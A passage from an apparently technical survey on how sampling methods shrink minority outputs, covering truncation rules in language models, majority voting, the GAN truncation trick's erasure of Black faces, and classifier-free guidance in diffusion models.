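| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

The writer's token usually ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally chose words the model ranked far lower. Sampling with k = 10 would have excluded the writer's token least often in news (15.7%) and most often in Wikipedia articles (20.4%). Books and Wikipedia articles were probably in the models' training data, so the rates for unfamiliar text may be higher. One news report from after the models' training had rates of 24.6% and 14.8% under the two models shown, but a single passage isn't enough to show whether unfamiliar text has higher rates.

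The excluded tokens were disproportionately from content words, such as nouns and verbs, rather than function words, such as "the" and "of". In a separate test on 600 texts with three sizes of GPT-2, top-k at 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words. At k = 50, the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. Claims differ mostly in their content words, so this pattern is worrying for minority views. But Garcés Arias and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-2 and did not control for how common each word was.

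Top-p sampling at 0.9 excluded 8.8% of the tokens humans chose. Of the two methods that set a minimum probability for each token, epsilon sampling excluded 4.2%, and eta sampling excluded 5.3% at its most permissive setting. Locally typical sampling did no better than top-p with τ = 0.9, and it excluded 54.9% with τ = 0.2.

Part of that gain comes from cutting less probability. The epsilon setting kept 96% of the models' probability, while top-p at 0.9 kept 92%. Top-p at 0.95 also kept 96% and excluded 4.7% of human tokens, only slightly more than epsilon, but it allowed an average of 211 tokens, compared with 91 for epsilon. In each of the five models, both epsilon and eta had a setting that excluded fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while allowing fewer tokens on average. For Falcon2-11B, epsilon excluded 6.2% of human tokens and allowed 39 tokens on average, while top-p excluded 10.1%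 and allowed 53.

Across all the rules, the percentage of human tokens excluded was close to the percentage of probability removed, which means people chose the deleted tokens about as often as the models predicted. If those tokens were mostly noise, people should have chosen them much less often. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a match on average does not prove the models right at individual positions, and the least likely tokens may still be mostly noise.

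They also tested whether lower exclusion makes generated text more like human writing. It did for Qwen2-7B, where a simple detector became clearly worse at recognising text sampled with epsilon or eta. The results for GPT2-XL were mixed, and some settings with lower exclusion made the text easier to detect. Nobody rated the quality of these texts, so the experiment does not measure how many bad tokens lower exclusion restored along with the good ones.

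### From tokens to passages and viewpoints

A sampler can't produce a passage if it excludes even one of the passage's tokens, so the share of human passages it could reproduce depends on how exclusions are distributed as well as on their overall rate. At a rate of 8% per token, it could reproduce only 19% of 20-token passages if exclusions were independent. But exclusions can cluster. Suppose 100 passages of 100 tokens each contain 800 excluded tokens in total. The sampler could produce none of the passages if each contains eight excluded tokens, but it could produce 90 of them if ten unusual passages contain 80 each.

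Losing a passage does not necessarily mean losing the viewpoint it expresses. Suppose a viewpoint has ten possible wordings of 20 tokens each, and each wording has an independent 19% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 88%. But if all ten wordings depend on the same rare name or technical term, deleting that token removes them all. The exclusion rate therefore measures the loss of particular word choices. Finding out which viewpoints have been lost requires sampling and classifying complete answers.

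### Groups and dialects

Most experiments on sampling and social groups measure how favourably the generated text describes a group named in the prompt. They don't measure whether the group would appear if the prompt didn't name it.

*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang et al., 2021) tested GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, all small models by current standards, on prompts such as "The Black person was known for". A classifier judged whether each continuation showed a negative view of the person. With GPT-2, the share of negative continuations rose from 35% under top-k sampling to 46% under nucleus sampling for Black people, from 24% to 36% for white people, and from 18% to 31% for straight people, but stayed at 53% for gay people. Nucleus sampling thus produced more negative continuations overall but smaller gaps between groups. Only the top-k runs used a temperature of 0.7, so temperature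 may explain much of the difference.

This test left out greedy decoding and beam search because they yielded too few texts to score. Sheng and colleagues included both in a test on dialect. They used 2,019 prompts in African American English and matching versions in what they call White-aligned English, and scored the sentiment of the continuations.

| GPT-2 decoding method | Negative after African American English | Negative after White-aligned English |
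|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 14% | 12% |
| Greedy | 15% | 14% |
| Top-k | 17% | 17% |
| Nucleus | 20% | 17% |

Nucleus sampling produced more negative text than the search methods for both dialects, but it also produced more positive text. After African American English prompts, positive continuations rose from 18% with beam search to 31% with nucleus sampling, and the neutral share shrank. The scores measure only sentiment, so they can't show whether the continuations stayed in the dialect of the prompt.

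Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, varied each decoding setting separately for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Settings that produced more diverse text also produced more negative text, but the gaps between groups narrowed. As the temperature rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the share of GPT-2's continuations that were negative increased from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap narrowed because the share rose faster for women, who had started with fewer negative continuations. Changing a setting could also reverse which group was favoured. With top-p, GPT-2's sentiment was more favourable to Christians at low values of p and more favourable to Muslims above about 0.65.

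Lowering the temperature can, through arithmetic alone, reduce negative text about two groups while widening the gap between them. Suppose a single two-way choice leads to negative text 45% of the time for one group and 35% for the other at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the shares fall to 40% and 22%, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 18.

In tests on later models, lowering the temperature increased social bias in some cases and reduced it in others. In *Bias Unveiled* (2024), which scores social bias in generated computer code, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's bias score from 28% to 65%. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that another model, Google's codechat-bison, became less biased as the temperature fell, and that no single temperature was best for all four models. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models*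 (2026), which covers stereotypes in Nepal, models' agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1, while changing top-p made little difference.

*DIF* (2025) reports no clear pattern between temperature and implicit bias. But the study sampled three answers per question and kept the most common one, which would hide some of the variation that a higher temperature adds.

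There is less evidence on which groups appear at all. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) found that minority castes and religions were much rarer in GPT-4 Turbo's stories than in the actual population. The paper calls this pattern winner-take-all, meaning that a small statistical advantage for one identity almost entirely excludes the others. Sharpening would produce the same pattern, but so could post-training, and the comparison did not vary the sampler. Raising the temperature only partly restores variety when model outputs stand in for survey respondents. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), higher temperatures made answers more varied, but answers from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model prompted to play different people, still varied too little.

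*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) separates the sampler's effect from the model's in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models that start with a text of all blanks and fill them in over several steps. The paper compares the identities in the finished text with the probabilities the model assigns to them. A slope of 1 in this comparison means that the output matches those probabilities, and a higher slope means that it exaggerates them.

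The slopes were 1.01 and 1.11 when the sampler filled one blank at a time at T = 1, in an order that ignored identity. They were 1.73 and 1.87 with two blanks per step and an order the paper calls "peeking". The order of filling can therefore enlarge a majority even without low temperature or truncation. The identity-blind order avoided this, but 75–87% of LLaDA's outputs under it contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, compared with 11% under peeking.

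### The dispute over min-p

Min-p, a recent truncation rule, has attracted bold claims and close scrutiny. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their example is a sentence about rainbows that should end in "light". At T = 3, the model assigns "light" a probability of only 34%. Top-p still allows "water" and "moisture" at this temperature, while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

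On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% with min-p at T = 1.5 and 0.7% with top-p. Both methods scored best at T = 0.7, where top-p was slightly ahead, with 36.1% to min-p's 35.2%. Min-p therefore limited the loss of accuracy at a high temperature, but a lower temperature was better if only accuracy mattered. In a survey with 54 valid responses, people also rated stories generated with min-p higher than those generated with top-p.

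Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed this evidence and rejected the claim. The original paper had omitted the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the scores. They included those ratings and ran 12 comparisons at the settings meant to give high diversity. After correcting for the number of tests, they found min-p significantly better in only one. They also tested nine model families and sizes on GSM8K with many settings. When every sampler got the same amount of tuning, min-p did about as well as the others. With a different prompt format, it did better than the others for two of 12 models.

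Schaeffer and colleagues also found problems in the automated ratings of creative writing. Nguyen and colleagues' min-p paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p, 52.0 rather than 50.1, and the lower of two for top-p, 50.1 rather than 50.4. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and ran a second survey, which they say confirms their findings. They also point to replications by other developers at medium and high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute their reading of the second survey, because min-p won only under conditions where all samplers scored worse than they did at other settings.

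The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly support a benefit from min-p at high temperatures, and Nguyen and colleagues found little difference between min-p and top-p at low temperatures. The evidence does not support a general advantage for min-p in quality or diversity.

Neither side tested whether minority modes survive. The first survey based each diversity rating on three stories, far too few to reveal the loss of a 5% mode. The min-p formula gives a better indication. Its threshold is proportional to the top token's probability, so it is low when probability is spread over many tokens and high when one token dominates. After "Donald", m = 0.05 sets the threshold at 4.8%, and all the alternatives to "Trump" together have 4%, so min-p would delete them all, just as top-p does. Epsilon sampling at 0.0009 would keep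 any alternative with a probability above 0.09%.

### Majority voting

Sharpening can also take place after the model has finished writing. In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, the system draws several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. With three votes, A wins if it appears at least twice:

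0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

| Number of votes | System returns A | System returns B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In this example, three votes have about the same effect as a temperature of 0.66, and 25 votes have about the same effect as 0.24. In the 70/25/5 example, five votes with ties broken at random reduce C from 5% to 0.7%. Unlike temperature, voting acts on whole answers. If A has one wording at 40% and B has six at 10% each, counting votes by answer favours B, while counting identical texts would favour A.

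When a question has one correct answer and the model gives it more often than any other answer, voting raises accuracy. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a small Qwen model on GSM8K. Going from two votes to eight raised its accuracy from 19% to 32% at T = 1 and from 30% to 41% at T = 0.6, so voting still helped after the lower temperature had sharpened the distribution.

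If the correct answer is B, a majority vote over 25 samples cuts the chance of returning it from 40% to 15%. If A and B are opinions, the system gives about 85% of users the majority view, although 40% of its samples disagreed. The system still has those samples when it counts the votes, so reporting the count along with the winner would preserve the 60/40 split.

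## The truncation trick in GANs and the loss of racial groups

The main thing to adjust when sampling from a GAN is which latent vectors the generator receives, because a GAN has no next-token probabilities to sharpen or cut. The usual adjustment, called the truncation trick, makes the typical picture look better. In the clearest test of its effect on groups of people, it also removed Black faces from the output of a generator that had been producing them about as often as they appeared in its training data.

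### Two versions of the trick

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) presented BigGAN, which draws each number in its latent vector from a standard normal distribution. Truncation redraws any number whose magnitude exceeds a threshold until it falls within the threshold. A lower threshold gives better individual images but less variety. BigGAN also receives a label for the category of object to draw, such as a dog breed, and truncation doesn't change this label, so the variety lost is within categories.

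StyleGAN, from Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, has an extra step. A small network first converts the random vector z into a second vector w, which controls the style of the image at every layer of the generator. The sampler computes the average of w over many random draws and moves each new w towards it:

w' = w_mean + ψ(w − w_mean)

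At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.5 every vector moves halfway to the average, and at ψ = 0 the generator produces the same face every time, apart from small random details such as the placement of hairs. Karras and colleagues also tried negative values, which move a vector past the average to the opposite side. This reversed age, colouring, hair length, glasses and often gender.

BigGAN's rule resembles top-p sampling, since it gives some latent vectors a probability of exactly zero. StyleGAN's rule is closer to temperature. If a coordinate x of the latent vector, measured from the average, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, multiplying it by ψ changes its density to one proportional to

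exp(−x² / 2ψ²) = [exp(−x² / 2)]^(1/ψ²)

This is the original density raised to the power 1/ψ², so ψ = 0.5 acts on the latent distribution like a temperature of 0.25. The match is only approximate for StyleGAN, because w is not exactly normally distributed.

### Why images near the average look better

Karras and colleagues attribute the gain in quality to truncation avoiding regions where training images are sparse, which the generator learns to draw badly. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling*, add an explanation based on the latent vectors. Some vectors are close neighbours of many others, so training samples the area around them more often. These well-trained vectors tend to cluster around the average. When Liang and colleagues sampled only vectors with many close neighbours, nearly all the faces looked good,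 and when they sampled only vectors with almost none, nearly all looked bad.

Unusual content is concentrated in the same regions that the model draws badly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored a thousand StyleGAN faces for realism and found that the low-scoring ones often contained hats, microphones or objects covering part of the face. A rule that removes the errors also removes valid but uncommon outputs, as happens with rare tokens in a language model.

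The same trade can happen before training. In *Instance Selection for GANs*, DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor (2020) discarded the least typical half of the photographs in each category of ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained a GAN on the rest. Precision rose from 0.66 to 0.77 and recall fell from 0.62 to 0.59. The least typical photographs of red foxes showed the animals partly hidden or from odd viewpoints. A user can undo truncation by setting ψ back to 1, but no sampler setting can restore a type of image that was removed from the training data.

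### A group at the edge of the latent space

Suppose a single latent number, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, determines which group a face belongs to, and one group occupies the region above 1.75. That group makes up 4% of samples. After StyleGAN's truncation, a sample falls in that region only if its original number was above 1.75/ψ. At ψ = 0.75 this threshold is 2.33, which 1% of samples exceed. At ψ = 0.5 it is 3.5, which 0.02% exceed.

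The table compares this group with three others.

| ψ | 4% group at the edge | 20% group at the edge | 50% group on one side of the average | 4% group at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 20% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 13% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 4.6% | 50% | 8.0% |

The last column shows that truncation does not erase a group just because it is small. A 4% group in a narrow band around the average would double its share at ψ = 0.5. But the average is computed over all samples, so it tends to lie near the majority, and a minority that looks different will usually be away from it.

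BigGAN's rule shrinks the group at the edge more sharply. A threshold of 2 cuts the group's share from 4% to 1.8%, and any threshold of 1.75 or less removes it completely.

Real latent vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the example still applies if a roughly flat boundary separates the groups, because then only the distance from the average towards that boundary matters. Karras and colleagues fitted flat boundaries for 40 facial attributes, and these boundaries separated faces more cleanly in StyleGAN's w than in the latent vectors of a traditional generator.

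### The test on faces

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens to real groups. They studied versions of StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a standard set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. Paid online workers labelled the perceived race of each person in 1,000 of the photographs, classing 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither.

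The workers then labelled 1,000 generated faces at each of three settings. Without truncation, the racial makeup of the generated faces closely matched that of the training data. Among faces labelled Black or white, Black faces made up 5.7% of the generated images (margin of error 1.7 points) and about 5.5% of the photographs. Given that margin, the generator could have lost about a quarter of the Black share, but not all of it.

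The ratio of white to non-white faces rose with each step of truncation, and at ψ = 0.5 the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%. If the workers found no Black faces in 1,000 images, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, so the result is consistent with the 0.02% in the example above but does not confirm it.

FFHQ alone can't show whether truncation favours white faces or whichever group is in the majority. Maluleke and colleagues therefore trained three more generators, each on 12,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset with race labels.

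| Black share of training photographs | Black share of generated faces without truncation |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |

The researchers generated 10,000 faces at each of 11 levels of truncation, from ψ = 1 to ψ = 0, and used an automatic classifier to label them by race. Truncation increased the white majority in the FFHQ model's output. In the model trained on 80% Black faces, it increased the share of Black faces.

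Maluleke and colleagues call this symmetric algorithmic bias, in which the algorithm exaggerates an imbalance in the data whichever group is in the majority. They distinguish it from data distribution bias, in which the model only reproduces the imbalance, and asymmetric algorithmic bias, in which the algorithm treats particular groups differently. By these definitions, the untruncated generators showed data distribution bias, and truncation added symmetric algorithmic bias.

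Although the mechanism is symmetric, the harm in practice need not be. FFHQ has 17 times as many white faces as Black ones, so truncating a model trained on it loses Black faces. Maluleke and colleagues suggest balanced training data as a remedy, which agrees with the 50% column in the earlier table. Balance can't help at ψ = 0, where every model produces a single face.

### Why people truncate anyway

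Maluleke and colleagues also showed workers pairs of generated faces and asked which was more likely to be fake. Workers judged faces made at ψ = 0.5 more realistic than untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons, and faces made at ψ = 0.75 in 55.4%. A developer who judges the generator one picture at a time would therefore choose the setting that erases the minority.

Some of this preference could come from the workers' bias. When they compared real photographs, they judged the white person's picture more authentic 55.2% of the time, and truncated sets contain more white faces. But this bias would account for less than two of the 8.7 points by which ψ = 0.5 beat an even split, even if the workers had the same bias against every non-white face and truncation removed all of them.

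Whether rare groups' faces look worse is less clear. Of the 25 highest-rated white faces from the FairFace models, none came from the model trained on 20% white faces. But among the top 500, each model produced about as many as expected from its share of white faces, and the same was true of Black faces. Many of the minority faces that truncation removes may therefore look as good as those it keeps.

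### How far to trust the labels

All these figures describe how strangers perceive a face. The categories are coarse, since "neither Black nor white" combines East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and other faces. Maluleke and colleagues chose them because finer labels were less reliable. In a check on 1,000 FairFace photographs, the workers agreed with the dataset's labels 76% of the time and confused Black and white least often.

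Random labelling errors cannot easily explain the main result. The workers used the same procedure at every setting, and careless labelling would tend to leave a few faces marked as Black even if none were present. Malformed faces do not explain it either. Workers could not assign a race to 41% of the lowest-rated quarter of the FairFace models' images, compared with 3% of the highest-rated quarter. Removing unclassifiable faces should raise the share of every labelled group, but the Black share fell.

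The classifier is less reliable. It was 84% accurate, and the earlier example of labelling errors showed that even a much more accurate classifier can hide the loss of a small group. Its results can show whether each group's share rises or falls across the 11 settings, but not the point at which a 4% group disappears. The evidence for the fall from 4% to 0% comes from the human labels.

### What FID and recall show

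Standard image scores also show a loss of variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that as ψ fell towards zero, StyleGAN's recall dropped to zero while precision stayed high. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better, usually gets worse too. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, measured an FID of about 37 for untruncated StyleGAN2 faces and 81 at ψ = 0.5. However, mild truncation can improve FID, because the score reflects image quality as well as variety. Brock and colleagues saw BigGAN's FID improve at first, then worsen sharply as they truncated further. A developer who tunes truncation for the best FID may therefore still lose a small group.

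Recall can miss a group becoming rarer. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several truncation methods, including one that replaced a random subset of latent vectors with the average. Every type of image was still possible, and recall rose slightly. They attribute the rise to an artefact of how their metric estimates the range of possible images from a sample. If half of all vectors were replaced, a group that made up 4% of images and did not include the average image would shrink to 2%.

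Clamping gave the best balance of quality and variety, judged by FID and by eye. It moves latent vectors in sparse regions to the nearest point on the edge of a denser region and leaves the others unchanged. In the one-dimensional example, clamping at 2 standard deviations keeps the edge group at 4%, while redrawing at the same threshold reduces it to 1.8%, but clamping below 1.75 would still erase the group.

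### Several averages instead of one

Truncating towards a single average works better for aligned portraits than for more varied images. In *Self-Distilled StyleGAN* (2022), Mokady, Cohen-Or and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on internet photographs of parrots. The average parrot was green, so truncation gave parrots of every colour greenish feathers. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) describes a related failure in a model that takes instructions such as "flower paintings". The further the sampler moves towards the overall average, the less the picture matches the instruction. The paper's remedy is to compute a separate average for each instruction.

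Mokady and colleagues had no labels, so they sorted 60,000 latent vectors into 64 clusters and moved each new vector towards the centre of the most similar cluster. They then showed people three versions of the same image and asked which looked most realistic. To make the comparison fair, they set the two kinds of truncation to give similar FID.

| Images | FID without truncation | FID with one average | Chose untruncated | Chose one average | Chose nearest cluster |
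|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrots | 3.1 | 9.2 | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Horses | 2.8 | 11.4 | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| Lions | 3.4 | 10.5 | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Dogs | 15.4 | 27.2 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| Bicycles | 3.7 | 11.9 | 16% | 40% | 44% |

People preferred both truncated versions to the original, even where FID had tripled or quadrupled, and they liked the cluster version best. The cluster version might also protect a minority group, since a face pulled towards a centre within its own group would stay in that group. A 4% group would contribute 2,400 of the 60,000 vectors, enough to fill two or three clusters of average size. But the vectors are sorted by overall visual similarity, so those faces could equally be scattered among clusters dominated by the majority. The experiment covered animals and bicycles, not groups of people.

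### Why the result outlasts GANs

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the leading image generators, but the face experiment still matters because it separates the effect of the sampler from that of the training data unusually well. The same FFHQ generator, with the same weights, produced Black faces at about their training share at ψ = 1 and none at ψ = 0.5. The generator was not fine-tuned later, and it took no prompts whose wording could differ from the training captions. The match at ψ = 1 covers only perceived race, and GANs can omit other content even without truncation, as the church generator described earlier did with people and cars.

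Guidance, a control in newer diffusion models, has a similar effect to truncation. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) reports that truncating a text-to-image GAN made its images match the prompts better but worsened FID, and compares this to guidance. Maluleke and colleagues proposed testing whether guidance exaggerates racial imbalances in the same symmetric way.

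## Classifier-free guidance in image generation

Text-to-image diffusion models often follow the prompt only loosely when they sample faithfully from the distribution they have learned. Classifier-free guidance, which nearly every large diffusion system uses, improves the match by amplifying the prompt's effect on the model's predictions. The guidance weight w plays much the same role as temperature in text generation, but it affects minority modes differently. Guidance makes images less likely if they are hard to recognise as examples of the prompt, whether or not they are rare.

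### From two scores to one formula

At each step, a diffusion sampler needs a score, the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture x would raise its log-probability fastest. Developers delete some captions at random during training, so that one network learns two scores. The conditional score, ∇ log p(x | c), takes the prompt c into account, and the unconditional score, ∇ log p(x), ignores it. Guidance combines them:

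guided score = (1 − w) ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(x | c)

At w = 1 the unconditional score drops out, so there is no guidance. At w = 7.5 the sampler takes 7.5 times the conditional score and subtracts 6.5 times the unconditional one. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists default weights of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for the newer FLUX.2.

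By Bayes' rule, log p(x | c) = log p(x) + log p(c | x) − log p(c). The last term is the same for every picture, so it doesn't affect the direction. Substituting the rest gives

guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(c | x)

which is the score of a distribution proportional to

p(x) · p(c | x)^w

Here p(c | x) is the probability that picture x goes with the prompt c. On the usual reading, guidance samples from this distribution.

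Suppose two equally common kinds of picture fit the prompt "a doctor". The doctor wears a white coat in kind A and ordinary clothes in kind B. The model gives the prompt a likelihood p(c | x) of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so 60% of samples should be A and 40% should be B.

| Guidance weight w | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 5% |
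| 12.5 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The pictures in B are good pictures of doctors, but guidance makes them less likely to be generated because fewer viewers would think of the word "doctor" on seeing them.

Temperature would raise the whole probability of a picture to a power, while guidance raises only p(c | x), so guidance does not shrink a group merely because it is small. Suppose that, of two kinds of picture, A makes up 90% and has p(c | x) = 0.6, while B makes up 10% and has p(c | x) = 0.9. At a guidance weight of w = 1, the split is 86/14 in favour of A. At w = 7.5, it is 30/70, so B is now the majority.

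If all pictures within a group are equally recognisable, one equation covers both cases:

guided odds = odds without the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds without the prompt)^w

A group therefore grows under guidance if the prompt makes it more common than it is without a prompt, and shrinks if the prompt makes it less common.

### Why the sampler misses its formula

The formula describes a distribution of finished images, but the sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. To sample from the formula's distribution, it would need the score of the noised version of that distribution at every noise level. Guidance instead combines the scores of two distributions that were noised separately, which gives a different result.

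The doctor example shows the mismatch if A and B are the only kinds of picture, with A at +1 on a line and B at −1. Early in sampling, noise hides which kind of picture is emerging, so each score points towards an average. The unconditional average is 0 and the conditional average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The guided sampler moves towards 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5, which is beyond A. No mixture of pictures at +1 and −1 can have an average of 1.5, and the formula's 95/5 split has an average of 0.91. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) likewise say in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* that the guided score no longer corresponds to any valid probabilistic model.

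In this example the sampler gets the split nearly right. Solving its equation numerically gives B a share of about 6%, against 4.6% from the formula. But the sampler can narrow the variety within a kind much more than the formula predicts. Suppose some feature, such as how much of the frame a face fills, has a standard deviation of 1 across all pictures and 0.5 across pictures that fit the prompt, and is normally distributed with the same average in both. At w = 3 the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.32, but a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way produces 0.5³, or 0.125. Jin and colleagues credit Arwen Bradley and Preetum Nakkiran with proving in 2024 that the sampler departs from the formula in one-dimensional cases like this.

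### Three stages of guided sampling

Jin and colleagues also work out when during sampling the pictures lose variety. They assume that the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) centred on zero. The conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each mode k, with weight π_k and centre μ_k. These Gaussians all have the same width, which is smaller than the unconditional distribution's. A noisy picture at time t is (1 − t) times a clean picture plus t times random noise, so sampling runs from t = 1 to t = 0.

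They call the earliest stage direction shift. Noise still obscures the individual modes, so the conditional score reflects only their weighted average, Σ π_k μ_k. Unguided sampling moves toward this average, while guidance changes the target to w times the average. In the doctor example, the target moves from 0.2 to 1.5. They prove that during the early steps, guided trajectories are on average closer to this new target than unguided ones. The target lies on the strong mode's side because that mode has more weight in the average.

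Mode separation follows as the noise fades. Every mode has a basin of attraction, the set of noisy pictures from which the sampler ends up at that mode. For two modes equally far from zero, Jin and colleagues prove that the weaker one keeps a region, the same for every w, where any trajectory stays on the weak mode's side. But they also show that trajectories passing within a certain distance of k times the average end at the strong mode, and that this distance grows in proportion to k. With A at +1 and B at −1, this affects all trajectories that pass between 0 and 0.4k. So the weak mode still has its basin, but early guidance has already carried most trajectories away from it.

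In the last stage, concentration, each trajectory is near one mode, and guidance strengthens the pull towards that mode's centre. Two trajectories that start close together near the same mode therefore finish closer together than they would without guidance. The images become cleaner and more typical, and vary less in pose or texture.

The claim that guidance is harmless during mode separation depends on the unconditional distribution having no modes of its own. It fails in the doctor example, where the unconditional distribution has two modes, A at 1 and B at −1. Suppose that, before the prompt is considered, a half-finished picture is three times as likely to become B as A. The unconditional average is then −0.5. The prompt raises the odds of A by a factor of 1.5, so B becomes only twice as likely as A and the average rises to −1/3. Unguided sampling still moves towards B. Guided sampling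 at w = 7.5 moves towards −6.5 × (−0.5) + 7.5 × (−1/3) = 0.75, which turns the picture back towards A. Real image models can produce many kinds of picture without a prompt, so guidance in the middle of the process may well erase minority modes too.

### Tests of early and late guidance

To test the theory, Jin and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 50 steps, switching between weights of 3 and 9 after the first fifth of the steps. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", a constant weight of 9 and the schedule with strong early guidance both gave mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours. Weak early guidance gave more varied rooms and colours. For a prompt about a parked bicycle, the two schedules with strong early guidance showed nearly every bicycle from the side. These comparisons were made by eye on a few prompts. The paper's appendix gives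 the weights in the opposite order to the one the schedules' names imply, presumably by mistake.

To test late guidance, the researchers started several images of a futuristic city from the same noise, added a small random disturbance a fifth of the way through, and measured how much the finished images differed. With a constant weight of 3, the mean squared difference between them was 0.0103. With weights of 3, then 1, then 5 for the last two fifths of the steps, it was 0.0025, and the flying cars were almost identical. Both schedules had an average weight of 3. This result agrees with the concentration stage, although it again comes from a single prompt.

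If guidance is harmful at the beginning and end of sampling, a schedule that is strong only in the middle should help. Jin and colleagues tried one in which the weight rises linearly to a peak halfway through and then falls. They also tried interval guidance, a method from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that applies guidance only within a window of steps, and a smooth curve based on the beta distribution. All schedules had the same average weight as the constant one. They measured diversity as the average squared distance between the visual features of 16 images for the same prompt, over 1,000 prompts.

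| Schedule, 10 steps | FID, w = 3 | FID, w = 9 | Diversity, w = 3 | Diversity, w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 28.3 | 39.0 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Straight rise and fall | 27.9 | 30.3 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| Beta curve | 28.7 | 32.2 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Interval only | 30.5 | 28.4 | 1.01 | 1.16 |

At w = 9, every alternative beat constant guidance on both measures and produced images that matched the prompt slightly better. ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences, rose from 0.22 to 0.93 with the linear rise-and-fall schedule. At w = 3, the schedules performed similarly, though interval guidance had the worst FID and the lowest diversity.

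Much of the advantage comes from using only 10 steps. With 20 steps at w = 9, diversity was 1.20 under constant guidance and 1.23 under the rise and fall, a gap of about 2.5%, compared with 13% at 10 steps. Interval guidance still had a much better FID, 25.4 against 29.1, but no more diversity than constant guidance.

The diversity scores also fit the theory less well than the pictures do. Under constant guidance they barely changed between w = 3 and w = 9, although the theory predicts a fall. Colour saturation doubled over the same range, and garish distortions may have raised the scores without making the content more varied. When the researchers moved the peak of their schedule, the score was 1.22 with the peak a fifth of the way through, 1.23 at two fifths, 1.20 at three fifths and 1.16 at four fifths. The theory predicts the low score for late guidance but not the high score for the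 early peak, which is where weak modes should be lost according to the theory. None of the tests counted modes, so the results can't show whether a rare layout vanished or the common ones just became more alike.

### Autoguidance

Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes what the sampler subtracts. It replaces the unconditional score with the score of a weaker version of the same model, given the same prompt:

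guided score = (1 − w) × weak model's score + w × full model's score

If both models split the doctors 60/40, their ratios cancel and the formula leaves the split at 60/40 for any w. If the weak model instead splits them 55/45, the formula gives 85/15 at w = 7.5, which is better than 95/5 but still far from 60/40.

According to Kim and colleagues, autoguidance shifts the balance between groups less than classifier-free guidance does, but it also improves the match to the prompt less. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they tested a related method, perturbed-attention guidance, which weakens the model by disturbing one of its internal layers. Using prompts for 33 occupations, they measured how far the share of women was from 50%. At the worst guidance setting, the average distance was 24.8 points, compared with 32.5 under classifier-free guidance. The prompt-matching score fell from 27.6 to 25.4.

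### Gains in accuracy without lower recall

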